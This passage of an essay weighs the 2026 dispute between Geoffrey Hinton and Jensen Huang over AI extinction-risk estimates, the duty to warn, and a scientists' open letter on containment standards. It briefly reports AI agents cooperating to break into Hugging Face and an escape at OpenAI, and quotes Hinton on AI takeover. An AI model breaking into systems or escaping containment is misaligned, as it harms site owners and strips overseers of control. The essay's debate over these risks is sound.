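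Hinton also disputed that events had proved him wrong. A few years ago, he said, people treated the idea of rogue agents talking among themselves as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The Guardian set this beside the attack on Hugging Face. His point is a fair one against "all of his predictions", and in any case an estimate about the coming decades can't have failed by 2026. But agents that cooperate to break into a website are far from ending humanity, and the break-in makes that outcome only somewhat more likely.

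On the day the interview appeared, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed an open letter with about 400 scientists. Constantin reports that the signatories want an international body that would keep a record of failures and set standards for containing models that can hack. Huang's position is closer to this than the quarrel makes it seem, though he disagrees with the scientists about who should set the standards. He told Klein that the escape at OpenAI was first of all a failure of containment, and he wants such failures found and fixed.

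Hinton's view of the labs' motives also differs from Huang's. Kennedy wrote in November that Hinton was pleased Anthropic was warning people about the dangers of its own technology. Hinton doesn't run an AI company, so the theory that warnings are a way to sell a product doesn't fit him well. Huang did not accuse him of that, and told Klein that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions.

The argument came back in the Chinese press at the end of November. *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (roughly, "AI godfather Hinton publicly rebuts Huang"; 21st Century Business Herald, 2026) reported Hinton's response to the charge of irresponsibility. He said that researchers who believe AI threatens human survival would be irresponsible to keep quiet about it. 快科技 repeated the story on 1 December. Both reports cover Huang's attack on the 10% estimate, but neither mentions the 0% he had given CBS.

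Hinton's answer is right but incomplete. A scientist who sincerely expects a disaster has no obligation to hide it, and Huang himself had said in March that warning is good. But a duty to warn doesn't justify sounding more certain than the evidence allows, which was the reasonable part of Huang's objection. Hinton mostly meets that standard, since he has said that his figure is a guess.

Huang's standard is harder to meet. If scientists may speak about a catastrophe only when they can calculate its probability, they will have to stay silent about anything that has never happened before. For most new dangers, this would only delay warnings until the first accidents supplied the data. Hinton worries that AI might not allow a first accident to learn from. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian. That is a good reason not to wait for the kind of proof Huang asked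 for, though a warning should at least come with some account of how the disaster would happen.
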